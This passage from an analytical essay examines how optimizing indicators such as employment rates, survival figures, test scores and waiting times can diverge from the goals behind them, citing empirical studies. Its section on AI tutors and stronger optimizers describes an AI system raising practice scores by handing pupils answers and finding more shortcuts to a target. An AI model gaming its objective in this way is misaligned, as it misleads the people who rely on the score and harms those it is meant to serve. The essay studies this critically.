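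The Soviet case supports the claim that a state can remove the option of living without a job, which does serious harm to the people it punishes and some harm to everyone who might have wanted to live differently. It is weaker evidence about the effects of optimizing an indicator, because the 1961 decree also reached people who held nominal jobs while running businesses on the side. An official who cared only about the employment rate would have left them alone. The Soviet government also ran a vast network of nurseries, which made paid work possible for many mothers who wanted it. Employment was high both because people gained options and because they lost others, and nobody can tell from the rate alone how much each contributed.

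### Survival figures and decisions to stop life support

Removing choices can do little to raise a score when nearly everyone would choose the functioning anyway. Wolff and de Shalit point out that affluent people who endanger their health by fasting are rare and matter little for public policy. They see more political importance in people who damage their health by the way they live and, even more, in people who refuse paid work. They conclude that the reasons for preferring capabilities to functionings are weaker than capability theorists usually assume.

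For nutrition or child survival, w is so close to 100 per cent that nearly all of any rise can come from new options. But even a very small group who decline can matter if an agency compares institutions with nearly equal scores, and survival after heart surgery is a good test of this.

Many hospitals report the share of patients who are alive 30 days after an operation. A few patients have severe complications and spend weeks on life support. Such a patient may decide that she does not want to go on, or, more often, her family may decide that she would not want to. If doctors withdraw life support on day 28, the hospital records a death within 30 days, but if they persuade the family to wait until day 31, it counts her as a survivor.

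Suppose a hospital group performs 5,000 operations, 100 patients die within 30 days, and 30 of those deaths follow a decision to stop treatment. Delaying those 30 deaths until after the 30-day cutoff would cut the reported death rate from 2.0 to 1.4 per cent without saving anyone. The patients would spend extra days on machines that they or their families had wanted to refuse.

Maxwell and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Changes in Survival after Cardiac Surgery Are Associated with the Thirty-Day Mortality Benchmark*, looked for signs of this in 595,089 American hospital records from 2005 to 2009. They calculated the risk of dying on each day after surgery and used a statistical method to find when the trend changed. It changed at day 6, when most patients without complications are recovering, and again at day 30, when deaths rose abruptly. They could think of no clear biological reason for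 the rise at day 30 and raised the possibility that doctors might be waiting for the deadline. But the confidence interval for the second change ran from day 20 to day 35, and waiting for the deadline would not explain a rise that began before day 30.

A later study had a better comparison. Massachusetts publishes deaths within 30 days, while New York also counts patients who die in hospital after that, so a New York hospital can't improve its score by delaying an in-hospital death past day 30. *Impact of Public Reporting of 30-day Mortality on Timing of Death after Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Hua et al., 2017) compared 24,864 bypass patients in Massachusetts with 63,323 in New York. About 2 per cent died in hospital in each state, and the daily risk of death did not change at day 30 or 31 in either state.

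The Massachusetts result is evidence against routine delay, at least after bypass operations. It can't exclude occasional delay, because only 524 of the patients died in hospital and most such deaths occur well before day 30. Neither study observed the conversations between doctors and families. Doctors have an incentive to override a patient's refusal, but these data don't show that they commonly act on it. Many doctors presumably care about what their patients want, and an optimizer designed only to raise the survival figure would lack that restraint.

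### Compulsory schooling

In April 1947 Britain raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15. Oreopoulos (2006) found that the share of pupils who left at 14 fell from 57 per cent to below 10 per cent within about three years. By the reasoning of the town example, this was a large reversal, because the government raised enrolment by forbidding a choice that more than half of pupils had been making.

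Few people would say that the law made those pupils less free over their lives, and with good reason. Many 14-year-olds left because their families needed the wages, so leaving was hardly a free choice. Others simply disliked school, but they were too young to judge what they were giving up. Another year of school takes up time a pupil could spend on other things, but it may open jobs and courses to her for the next fifty years.

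The evidence is mixed on whether laws requiring an extra year of school widen people's later options. Oreopoulos estimated that the extra year raised later earnings by about 15 per cent. Devereux and Hart (2010), in *Forced to be Rich?*, reanalysed the same survey and found an average gain of only about 3 per cent, with 4 to 7 per cent for men and none for women. Pischke and von Wachter (2008), in *Zero Returns to Compulsory Schooling in Germany*, found no gain from similar laws in West Germany. Earnings are only a rough guide to later freedom, since a person may gain confidence or read for pleasure without earning more. Still, these results are a reason to check what each law achieved before assuming that it widened anyone's options.

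Attendance is also easier to compel than learning. Wolff and de Shalit observe that some children leave school functionally illiterate even in countries that prosecute parents for keeping them at home. They also argue that a government can't guarantee that people eat properly without force-feeding them, or that everyone has shelter without locking some people up.

The case for compulsion weakens as pupils grow older. A 17-year-old with an apprenticeship offer can judge her own prospects fairly well, and she loses the apprenticeship if the law keeps her in class. The goal of maximizing years of schooling provides no reason to end compulsion at 15 or 18. At some age, which varies by pupil, another compulsory year takes away more freedom than it adds.

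### Functioning or capability as the aim of policy

Philosophers who favour the capability approach disagree about how often a government may aim at functionings directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sen and Nussbaum usually defend capability as the aim, arguing that it lets people choose among many ways of life. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities accordingly includes the right to seek work on an equal basis with others, but no obligation to have a job.

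Nussbaum makes exceptions. She thinks governments may require some functionings of children, who need them to become capable adults, and that some matters of health and safety may justify limiting adults' choices too. Promoting the nourishment and health of people who can't choose, such as those with advanced dementia, is similarly acceptable because it takes away no choice they could otherwise have made.

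In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) works through Nussbaum's statements and finds five categories in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings. He argues that some of these categories tend to expand, so interventions meant as exceptions could become common. He says the extent depends on how high a minimum the government guarantees, how many capabilities are on its list, and how it treats people who lose capabilities through their own choices. A higher minimum leaves people less room to refuse, which resembles the problem with the employment target.

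The philosopher Richard Arneson is less worried about paternalism. He holds that some ways of living are objectively better than others, and on a view like his, an option may do little for someone who never uses it. If 12 people in the town would live better with jobs, the rise to 97 per cent could be good for them even though they didn't want it. But a defender of that view would need to show that a job keeps its value when someone takes it under threat. Much of what people value in work, such as pride in having earned a place, may depend on having chosen it.

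Sen offers a partial compromise, which he calls refined functioning. He describes fasting as "choosing to starve when one does have other options", so it is a different functioning from starving. Likewise, working when one could have declined differs from working because there was no alternative. A government could aim at chosen work without valuing options that nobody takes up, and the 12 would then add nothing to its score.

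Wolff and de Shalit think that capability theorists have paid too little attention to whether people can keep what they have. A casual labourer and a tenured professor both count as employed today, but only the professor can plan on staying employed. A high but precarious wage can even give the same expected income as a lower, safer one, so Wolff and de Shalit prefer to record separately how much someone has and how secure it is. According to de-Shalit and Wolff's *On Fertile Functionings* (2013), Nussbaum took up the idea under the name "capability security".

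Adding security to an employment indicator would improve it, but the score could still rise as freedom fell. A man banished to a state farm for parasitism had very secure work, but he lacked a genuine opportunity, which is the other half of Wolff and de Shalit's proposal. In their sense, a person has a genuine opportunity to achieve something only if it is reasonable to expect her to take the necessary steps, given what she would have to sacrifice in other areas of life. The single mother has a formal opportunity to take the distant full-time job, but they don't think she has a genuine one, because the job might harm her children, her health and her peace of mind.

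This doesn't give everyone a right to decline work at other people's expense. Wolff and de Shalit also weigh how well off the person already is, the burden her refusal places on others, and any obligations she has. A healthy man with a good job offer nearby and no one to care for has a weaker claim to support than the single mother. In most cases, they even prefer to base help on what people have achieved. If one man insulates his house and his neighbour spends the money on cable television, it is reasonable for a later government insulation grant to go to the neighbour, because his house is still cold.

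Their standard changes how the town's official should interpret the 85 per cent. Whether someone counts as having good alternatives, or as working because they have none, depends on which costs it is reasonable to ask a person to bear. Wolff and de Shalit leave the details of that judgement to democratic politics and expect different societies to settle it differently. An optimizer therefore can't find w by collecting more employment data, because w depends partly on a judgement that the people of the town have to make.

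## Causal failure: acting on the indicator instead of its causes

An official can raise the employment rate by ending carers' allowances, without giving anyone a better job. Before the allowances end, the rate is a fair guide to people's options, because people with good job offers tend to accept them. It becomes a poor guide once carers take jobs because they have lost their allowances.

### Seeing a high score and setting one

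Suppose that a pupil's test score is the sum of her skill, G, and the effect of any coaching she has had in exam technique, C:

M = G + C.

Coaching raises a pupil's score but not her skill. Suppose skill and coaching vary independently among pupils, with standard deviations of 8 and 6 points, the same figures as in the earlier job-programme example. The score then has a correlation of 0.8 with skill, and pupils who score 20 points above the mean are, on average, 12.8 points above the mean in skill.

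That prediction is right for pupils who already have such scores. But if a school takes a typical group of pupils and coaches each of them until she scores 20 points above average, their skill will be the same as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(G | M = m) is the distribution of skill among pupils whom we see scoring m. P(G | do(M = m)) is the distribution of skill after someone sets every pupil's score to m while leaving her skill alone. In this example the averages are

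E[G | M = m] = 0.64m and E[G | do(M = m)] = 0.

A school can get a high-scoring class in at least three ways.

| How the school gets a class that scores 20 points above average | Average skill of the class, in points above average |
|---|---|
| It admits pupils who already have that score | 12.8 |
| It coaches a typical group of pupils | 0 |
| It teaches a typical group until their skill has risen by 20 points | 20 |

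Anyone who sees only the scores can't tell these classes apart. Checking the correlation between score and skill may not help either. If coaching adds 10 points to every pupil's score, the correlation stays at 0.8 and the pupils keep the same ranking, but the old formula now overestimates everyone's skill by 6.4 points.

Coaching can also do harm by taking time from ordinary lessons. Suppose an hour of lessons adds one point to both a pupil's skill and her test score, while an hour of coaching adds three points to her score alone. Moving one hour from lessons to coaching leaves her score two points higher and her skill one point lower than they would have been. Each additional hour moved has the same effect, so even a moderate amount of coaching does harm.

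### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases of causal failure by where the intervention takes place.

A government may act on something that causes both the indicator and the goal. For example, villages with a paved road may have higher school enrolment because children can get to school, and their residents may be freer because they can reach jobs, clinics and markets. If the government paves a road to every village, enrolment and freedom both rise. But officials can no longer use enrolment to tell which villages need help, because the remaining differences in enrolment have other causes, such as whether the teacher turns up. If road access accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in both enrolment and freedom, and the rest was independent, their correlation would fall from 0.8 to zero once every village had a road.

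This is the mildest case, since the roads did real good. Manheim and Garrabrant state that the outcome need not be worse than without the intervention. The danger comes later, if the government keeps using enrolment to decide where to spend money.

A government may instead act on a step between the goal and the indicator. People with good job offers accept them, and people who accept job offers count as employed. If the government makes people accept whatever offer they get, employment rises whether or not the offers are good. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, such an intervention makes the indicator independent of the goal and may leave the goal unchanged. Real freedom may well fall, though, because it includes being able to turn down a bad offer.

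Finally, a government may change the measure itself. A health ministry that lowers the weight cutoff for classing a child as underweight will immediately report better nutrition, even if no child has eaten more. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades. If she alters only some of them, the grades still partly reflect what pupils have learned.

A mistake about causes can also mislead someone who only selects. Suppose a charity believes that enrolment itself makes villagers free and uses it to find the freest villages among those with paved roads. Enrolment doesn't predict freedom there, because road access was the only link between the two. Manheim and Garrabrant think this resembles extremal failure, because the charity is looking in a region where the usual relation doesn't hold. It is not causal failure, since the charity hasn't changed anything in the villages.

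### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers often can't wait years to see whether a treatment saves lives, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome patients care about, yet the treatment makes that outcome worse. The paper shows that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the formal standards statisticians had proposed. Researchers therefore can't predict whether a treatment helps or harms patients just from knowing that both steps are beneficial.

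The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele set out conditions that rule the paradox out, together with three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* repeats:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, by a route that bypasses the surrogate?
- Might the surrogate and the outcome go together only because something else affects both?
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome?

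If the answer to all three is "probably not", the surrogate is fairly safe to use, although this remains a matter of judgement.

Direct harm is the simplest to show with numbers. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by one unit, which adds two points to the outcome, but also directly lowers the outcome by three points. The patient ends up one point worse off.

Doing more homework and knowing more may have a common cause, because keen pupils both study harder and pay attention in class. If extra homework mostly reduces pupils' sleep, a school that makes everyone do more could leave them knowing less.

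An employment programme can reduce freedom even when jobs increase it on average, because the effect of a job differs from person to person. Suppose that a town has 100 people out of work, 60 of whom care for a relative. A job would make each of the other 40 freer by four points on some scale, but would make each carer less free by one point because it would take up the only time she has for anything else. On average, a job adds one point of freedom. If a programme gets 30 carers into work and none of the others, employment rises but total freedom falls by 30 points.

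### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats and hoped the drugs would also prevent the deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. The investigators first gave the drugs to everyone, and a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. They then randomly assigned each of those 1,727 to receive either that drug or a placebo. Judged by the indicator, the treatment had therefore already worked in every patient who was randomized.

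According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped giving them. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

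Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused most of the additional deaths. They killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, so doctors who watched for milder side effects would have had no warning.

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the investigators stopped that part early too, because too many patients died of cardiac causes in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

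CAST also shows that observing a good value on an indicator is different from producing it by treatment. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40 per cent fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular heartbeats than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who saw the beats disappear could therefore correctly expect that patient to do better than most, but should not have kept suppressing the beats with encainide or flecainide.

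CAST is stronger evidence than the diabetes trial ACCORD because it compared a drug with a placebo in patients who had all responded to the drug, so poor response to treatment can't explain the deaths. The drugs most likely harmed the heart directly, though the investigators didn't know how. The extra beats may also have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case even a harmless drug that suppressed them would have done little good.

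### Benefit sanctions in Switzerland

A benefit sanction is a temporary cut in benefits for someone who breaks the rules, such as by applying for too few jobs or refusing a suitable one. *How effective are unemployment benefit sanctions?* (Arni, Lalive and van Ours, 2013) found that sanctions in Switzerland led people to take jobs that paid less and ended sooner. An earlier working paper (Arni, Lalive and van Ours, 2009) gives figures for 23,961 spells of unemployment that began in seven cantons in 1998 and 1999.

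Swiss sanctions were severe, stopping the whole benefit for up to 60 working days. A "suitable" job could be up to two hours' travel from home and pay as little as 68 per cent of the person's previous earnings. Before imposing a sanction, officials sent a warning and gave the person about two weeks to explain. About one in five unemployed people received a warning, and 8 per cent lost benefits.

A sanction warning raised the rate at which people left unemployment for a job by 17 per cent, and a cut raised it by a further 16 per cent. The rate at which people left without a job rose by 89 per cent after a warning and a further 67 per cent after a cut, more than tripling in total. Sanctions did raise employment, because far more people left for jobs than without them. But the number of people on the unemployment register falls whether or not those who leave have found work, so a minister who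 looked only at that number would have counted every departure as a success for sanctions.

Arni and colleagues used their model to estimate what would have happened to the warned group without any warnings or cuts.

| People who later earned something | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time unemployed | 244 days | 277 days |
| Average earnings over the next two years | 71,944 francs | 78,113 francs |

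They found work or left the register about 33 days sooner but lost earnings worth about 63 days' pay, for a net loss of about 30 days' pay. The estimated share of people who earned nothing over the two years rose from about 7 to 11 per cent.

The threat of a sanction also affects people who never receive one. Arni and colleagues compared strict and lenient job centres and estimated that a stricter policy would get the average unemployed person off the register about nine days sooner but reduce their later earnings, for a net loss of about four days' pay.

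Officials did not hand out sanctions at random, so these estimates depend on a statistical model that corrects for hidden differences between people, such as motivation. Without the correction, people who received a warning appear to find jobs about 5 per cent more slowly than others, instead of 17 per cent faster. The estimated effect of a warning on later earnings is almost the same either way, so the loss of earnings is probably the more reliable finding.

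Economists expect people to respond to a sanction by searching harder and by accepting lower wages. Searching harder may turn up a better offer, which would increase a person's freedom. Accepting a lower wage gets her out of unemployment sooner but doesn't improve her offers. The Swiss earnings suggest that accepting lower wages was an important part of the response.

### Benefit sanctions in Britain

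The UK's Department for Work and Pensions found a more extreme pattern among people on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, in *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023). Sanctioned claimants left the benefit sooner because more of them left with no recorded wages, while fewer left for paid work. After leaving the group required to search most intensively for work, sanctioned claimants earned £34 a month less than others over six months. People with no recorded wages may still have had some income, since the figures cover only wages taxed through an employer and miss most self-employment.

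If this is correct, sanctions reduced the number of claimants without helping more people into work. But the comparison has a serious weakness, as the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute, explains in *New DWP study on sanctions may not be all it seems* (2023). Job centre staff often sanction people for not looking hard enough for work, and such people would probably have been slower to find a job anyway. Before their claims, sanctioned claimants had earned an average of £162 a month, compared with £349 for the others. DWP adjusted for earlier earnings and other recorded differences but, unlike the Swiss study, not for unrecorded ones. The IFS concludes that the employment result deserves little weight. It did not assess the earnings result.

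Most other evidence contradicts DWP on employment. The IFS lists six papers from Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland that all found higher employment after a sanction. DWP also summarizes a National Audit Office review of a larger group of studies, in which twelve studies found that sanctions made people more likely to leave benefits for work, and all four studies that looked at earnings found a reduction. Together, the studies suggest that sanctions usually get people into work sooner and into worse-paid jobs.

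The British averages also cover groups with different results. Sanctioned men, and sanctioned claimants with a partner or a health condition, moved into paid work faster than similar claimants who were not sanctioned, while sanctioned claimants with children did so 7 per cent more slowly. These comparisons have the same weakness as the overall one. But if they are even roughly right, VanderWeele's question about different people applies, because a sanction may move some people into work and mainly make others poorer.

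DWP argues that sanctions should also get credit for encouraging everyone else to look for work, an effect it did not try to measure. The IFS agrees that this effect could be large. Sanctions could also support freedom, because a government that can check whether claimants are looking for work may be able to pay more generous benefits, which would give everyone more security if they lost a job. DWP cites theoretical papers in which some sanctions improve welfare overall. Ending all sanctions therefore might not make people freer, though the speed at which people leave benefits is still not a good measure of their freedom.

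The British government has been slow to improve on this evidence. Markson (2023) reports in *Long-suppressed DWP report shows benefits sanctions 'slow progress into work'* that DWP finished the analysis in August 2020 and released it only after a freedom of information request. In November 2025, a bishop in the House of Lords asked for recent assessments, and the minister referred him to the same draft (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Leicester asks about benefit sanctions*, 2025). The Swiss and British studies aren't fully independent, since Arni told a UK parliamentary committee that he had done some consultancy for DWP on its report.

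### AI tutors and practice scores

Scores on practice exercises normally show how well pupils understand the material, because pupils who understand it get more answers right. An AI system that gives pupils the answers can raise their scores without improving their understanding.

Hamsa Bastani, a professor at the Wharton School, and her colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils. Some practised mathematics with GPT Base, which gave unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards and guidance from teachers, and a control group had no AI. All the pupils then took an exam without help. PsyPost reports the results in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

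| Tool | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers' explanation is that pupils with GPT Base relied on it to solve the problems and didn't learn the underlying ideas well enough. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought GPT Base much better than no AI, when it was worse. It would also have expected large exam gains from GPT Tutor, but the researchers detected none.

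GPT Tutor raised practice scores more than GPT Base but did less harm. How much an indicator rises is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and what pupils do to raise it matters more. Pupils could skip the thinking with GPT Base, while the safeguards in GPT Tutor made that harder.

The GPT Tutor result suggests that AI help does not have to prevent learning. But it comes from one experiment in one subject with GPT-4, now an old model, and other AI tutors may do better or worse.

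Exam scores are also only indicators, since a pupil who passes may forget the material by the summer. In this experiment, exam scores were still more informative than practice scores because pupils took the exam without the AI.

### Why stronger optimizers are still more dangerous

None of these cases involved extreme values. The heart drugs reduced extra heartbeats towards the level found in healthy people, Swiss sanctions shortened unemployment by about a month, and pupils did well on their exercises. The argument against maximizing functionings assumes that mild optimization loses mostly noise and that the link between indicator and freedom breaks only outside the usual range. Causal failure is an exception, because even a mild intervention can do harm.

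Strength still matters, because a stronger optimizer has more ways to raise the score. Suppose a ministry knows four ways to raise employment, two of which improve people's options. If it picks the cheapest, and each is equally likely to be the cheapest, it has an even chance of picking one that helps. Suppose an AI system finds 30 ways, three of which improve people's options. If it also picks the cheapest, under the same assumption, its chance of picking one that helps is one in ten.

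The example depends on useful methods becoming a smaller share of the total. This is plausible, because a method that improves people's options has to change their lives in a particular way, while one that only raises the rate can work through the benefit rules, the definition of employment or people's fear of losing their homes. But a stronger optimizer might also make useful methods easier to carry out, for instance by designing better training or matching carers with part-time jobs near their homes. If those methods became the easiest way to raise the rate, a stronger optimizer would help people.

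Garrabrant was less worried about causal failure. In his 2017 list he wrote that people often avoid the naive form of the mistake, and that most examples he could think of sounded silly, such as eating caviar to become rich. He could not think of a good example for AI. He thought that most AI systems did not act in settings where the problem arose, and that when it did arise, the errors were "easily avoided".

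He was right that people can avoid the naive mistake. The CAST investigators knew that extra heartbeats predicted sudden death, but they ran a trial because they also knew this did not prove that suppressing the beats would help. Avoiding the mistake was hard, though. The trial needed well over a thousand patients, and dozens more people died on the drugs than on placebo before the answer was clear.

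His remark about AI systems has held up less well. The AI tutors changed how pupils practised, and that was enough for practice scores to stop tracking learning. Garrabrant's remedy is to work out what causes what and check that raising the indicator advances the goal. This helps an optimizer that is trying to achieve the goal. But an AI system trained only to raise practice scores meets its training objective when it gives pupils the answers, and a better understanding of causes would help it find more ways to do so.

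People could still test such a system's plans before using them, as the CAST investigators tested the drugs. That trial gave a clear answer because the investigators could count deaths. A ministry that ran an equally careful trial of benefit sanctions could count jobs, earnings and perhaps evictions, but it would still have no direct count of the options people had gained or lost.

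## Gaming by schools, hospitals and job programmes under targets

The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide wanted their patients to live, and they gained nothing from a steady heartbeat if the patient died. But a head teacher whose job depends on her school's pass rate benefits from a higher rate even if her pupils have learned nothing. If she raises the rate to protect her job and it stops tracking what pupils can do, the failure is adversarial.

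### How people exploit an indicator

Regressional, extremal and causal failure can happen to an official working alone, but adversarial failure needs at least one other person with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways adversarial failure can start. The other person may already have her own aims and know that the official will choose by the indicator, or the official may create the motive by attaching a reward to the score. They call the second a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

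People exploit indicators through noise, extremes or causal shortcuts. A training provider that surveys its clients three times and reports the best result is exploiting noise. A job programme paid for every hour its clients work may exploit extremes by pushing them into 80-hour weeks, where more hours no longer mean a better life. A teacher who drills exam technique because she fears dismissal is taking a causal shortcut.

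Exploiting random errors in scores can be hard to detect. Suppose a consultant draws up a shortlist from 1,000 job programmes for a ministry to choose from, and half of the 1,000 would pay her a commission. In each half, 250 programmes have scores that are too high and 250 have scores that are too low. She lists the 250 overrated programmes that would pay her and the 250 underrated ones that would not. Half of the programmes on her list would pay her, the same share as among all the candidates, so the list looks fair. But the ministry picks the programmes with the highest scores, and if the errors are large, nearly all of those would pay her. Manheim and Garrabrant give a short algebraic model of this trick.

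People connect gaming by schools, hospitals and job programmes with Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated in the 1970s. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Much of the policy evidence that people cite for Goodhart's law is really about Campbell's law. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) even explains Goodhart's law by saying that people change their conduct when they know their data will be used to control them.

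This evidence applies only partly to a single optimizer, such as an AI system that a ministry tells to raise employment. How often hospital staff falsify waiting times depends on how much they fear for their jobs, how likely they are to be caught and how much they care about their patients. We can therefore infer little about an AI system from how often staff cheat. Their methods are more informative, because an AI system searching for easy ways to raise a score could find the same ones. The system would also have to act through job centres and employers, who might game any targets it set for them.

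People sometimes deliberately keep a score low, too. Bevan and Hood describe how Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. An optimizer that maximized only this year's score would have no reason to hold back.

### Two kinds of pressure on Texas high schools

In 1993 Texas began rating its schools on test results, a system that later became a model for the federal No Child Left Behind Act. A high school's rating depended mainly on the share of tenth-graders who passed exams in mathematics, reading and writing. Newspapers printed the ratings. A school rated Low-Performing faced an inspection that could lead to dismissals or closure, while a high rating such as Recognized could bring a bonus of up to $5,000.

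Pass rates rose quickly. In eighth-grade mathematics they went from about 58 to 91 per cent in six years, though one analysis found that the tests had also become easier. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) tracked the college records and earnings at age 25 of 887,713 pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999.

The economists used the state's rising standards to study this. To avoid the lowest rating, a school needed a pass rate of 25 per cent in 1995, and the requirement went up by five points a year. A school with an expected pass rate of about 37 per cent was therefore safe in 1995 and in serious danger by 1998, even if its pupils were no different. The economists compared pupils at the same school in safe and dangerous years, allowing for statewide changes. They did the same for schools close to a Recognized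 rating.

The two kinds of pressure had opposite effects on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam.

| Effect on low-scoring pupils | Pressure to avoid Low-Performing | Pressure to reach Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | 4.7 points more | No clear change |
| Attended a four-year college | 1.9 points more | 1.8 points less |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | 1.3 points more | 0.7 points less |
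| Yearly earnings at 25 | $298 more | $748 less |

These pupils earned an average of about $14,000 a year at 25, so the gain was about 2 per cent and the loss about 5 per cent. Neither kind of pressure had a clear long-run effect on pupils who had passed their eighth-grade exams.

The likely explanation is that special education pupils' scores did not count towards the school's rating. These pupils could still sit the tests, and they could graduate without passing. A typical school in danger of the lowest rating had 212 pupils in a year group, of whom roughly 90 had failed eighth-grade mathematics. That was too many to move into special education, so the school had to teach them. A typical school close to the Recognized rating had 114 pupils in a year group, and fewer than 20 of them had failed, so moving a handful into special education could be enough to reach the rating.

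Schools close to a Recognized rating seem to have moved low-scoring pupils into special education. These pupils became 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter it between eighth and tenth grade, from a usual rate of about 2 per cent. They also took about one fewer mathematics course for every nine pupils. When Deming and colleagues controlled for special-education placement, they no longer found long-run harm. This is consistent with the placements causing the harm but doesn't prove it, because the pupils whom schools chose to move may have differed in other ways.

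Texas counted a group, such as Hispanic pupils, only if it made up at least a tenth of the school. Where a weak group fell just short of that size and so put no pressure on the school, the economists found effects close to zero, which further supports the main result.

The study can't show whether Texas pupils were better off under the ratings than without them, since every school in it was rated. But a teacher can't easily fake a former pupil's wages at 25, so the gains in earnings are much better evidence than the pass rates.

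### Job-training centres and short-run results

From 1982 the Job Training Partnership Act funded training for poor Americans at more than 600 local centres. States rewarded centres whose clients had jobs and good wages when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. In some states a successful centre could add 20 to 30 per cent to its budget.

Trainees' job placement rates and early earnings don't show what the training achieved. Suppose one applicant has an 80 per cent chance of finding work without training and 82 per cent with it, while another would go from 30 to 45 per cent. The second gains far more, but a centre that wants a high placement rate will prefer the first. Choosing applicants in this way is called cream skimming. Early earnings can also understate the benefit of training when it leads people to go on studying, which lowers their earnings for a while and raises them later.

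Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used data from an experiment at 16 training centres to test the official measures. The centres randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group with access to the programme or to a control group that had to wait 18 months. The economists sorted adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as education, age and training centre, and calculated how much the programme had raised each group's earnings and employment. They then checked whether the groups with the best short-run results had gained most.

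The official measures did not reliably predict long-run gains. The economists tested four official measures against four kinds of long-run gain, separately for men and women, and 20 of the 32 relationships were negative. In the only relationship that was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, groups of women with higher hourly wages on leaving the programme had gained less employment over 18 months. With so many tests, this result could easily be chance. The best evidence for the official measures was that groups of men with more people in work after 13 weeks tended to have larger earnings gains over 30 months, but this relationship just missed significance.

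No official measure explained more than about an eighth of the variation in gains between groups. Part of the reason may be that the gains are uncertain, especially over 30 months, because the economists had earnings records for far fewer people over that period. This uncertainty would make even a good measure look worse than it is. But Heckman and colleagues also reviewed five earlier studies of job programmes and found results ranging from strongly negative to mixed. The most favourable study examined a programme that trained welfare recipients only as home health aides.

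These figures are not evidence of gaming, because a measure can have almost no relation to its goal even when everybody is honest. The evidence on whether centres picked the applicants with the best prospects is mixed. At four of the centres, people who were black, had not finished high school or had not worked recently were less likely than others to enrol after being accepted, though some may have dropped out by choice. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured applicants with poor prospects even though the rewards encouraged the opposite, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest.

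Cream skimming would not have wasted much money. If we assume that training leaves people in the same order of earnings, women gained roughly the same amount from the 20th percentile of earnings to the 90th, so a centre that chose the stronger applicants in that range would have produced about as much benefit as one that chose the weaker. The objection to cream skimming within that range is that it is unfair, since it excludes the people with the fewest options.

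### Gaming of English health targets

In the early 2000s the English health service set targets for waiting times, published a rating of up to three stars for each organization, and sometimes dismissed managers who did badly. Bevan and Hood called this "targets and terror". Reported results improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, and 10, 16 and 22 per cent of the people on their respective waiting lists had been waiting that long.

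Some of the improvement was false. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times to just under eight minutes. Emergency departments brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring their waits. Some kept patients outside in ambulances until they were sure of seeing them within four hours. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find an emergency patient a bed, and staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

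One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Nobody audited the figures systematically, so it is uncertain how common this was. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organizations had manipulated their data. The University of Oxford's *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited* summarizes their paper as finding that management by targets always creates gaming, a much stronger claim than those figures support. The official waiting times also seemed too good. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed remembered leaving within that time. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the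 improvement was real.

### Did the four-hour target save lives?

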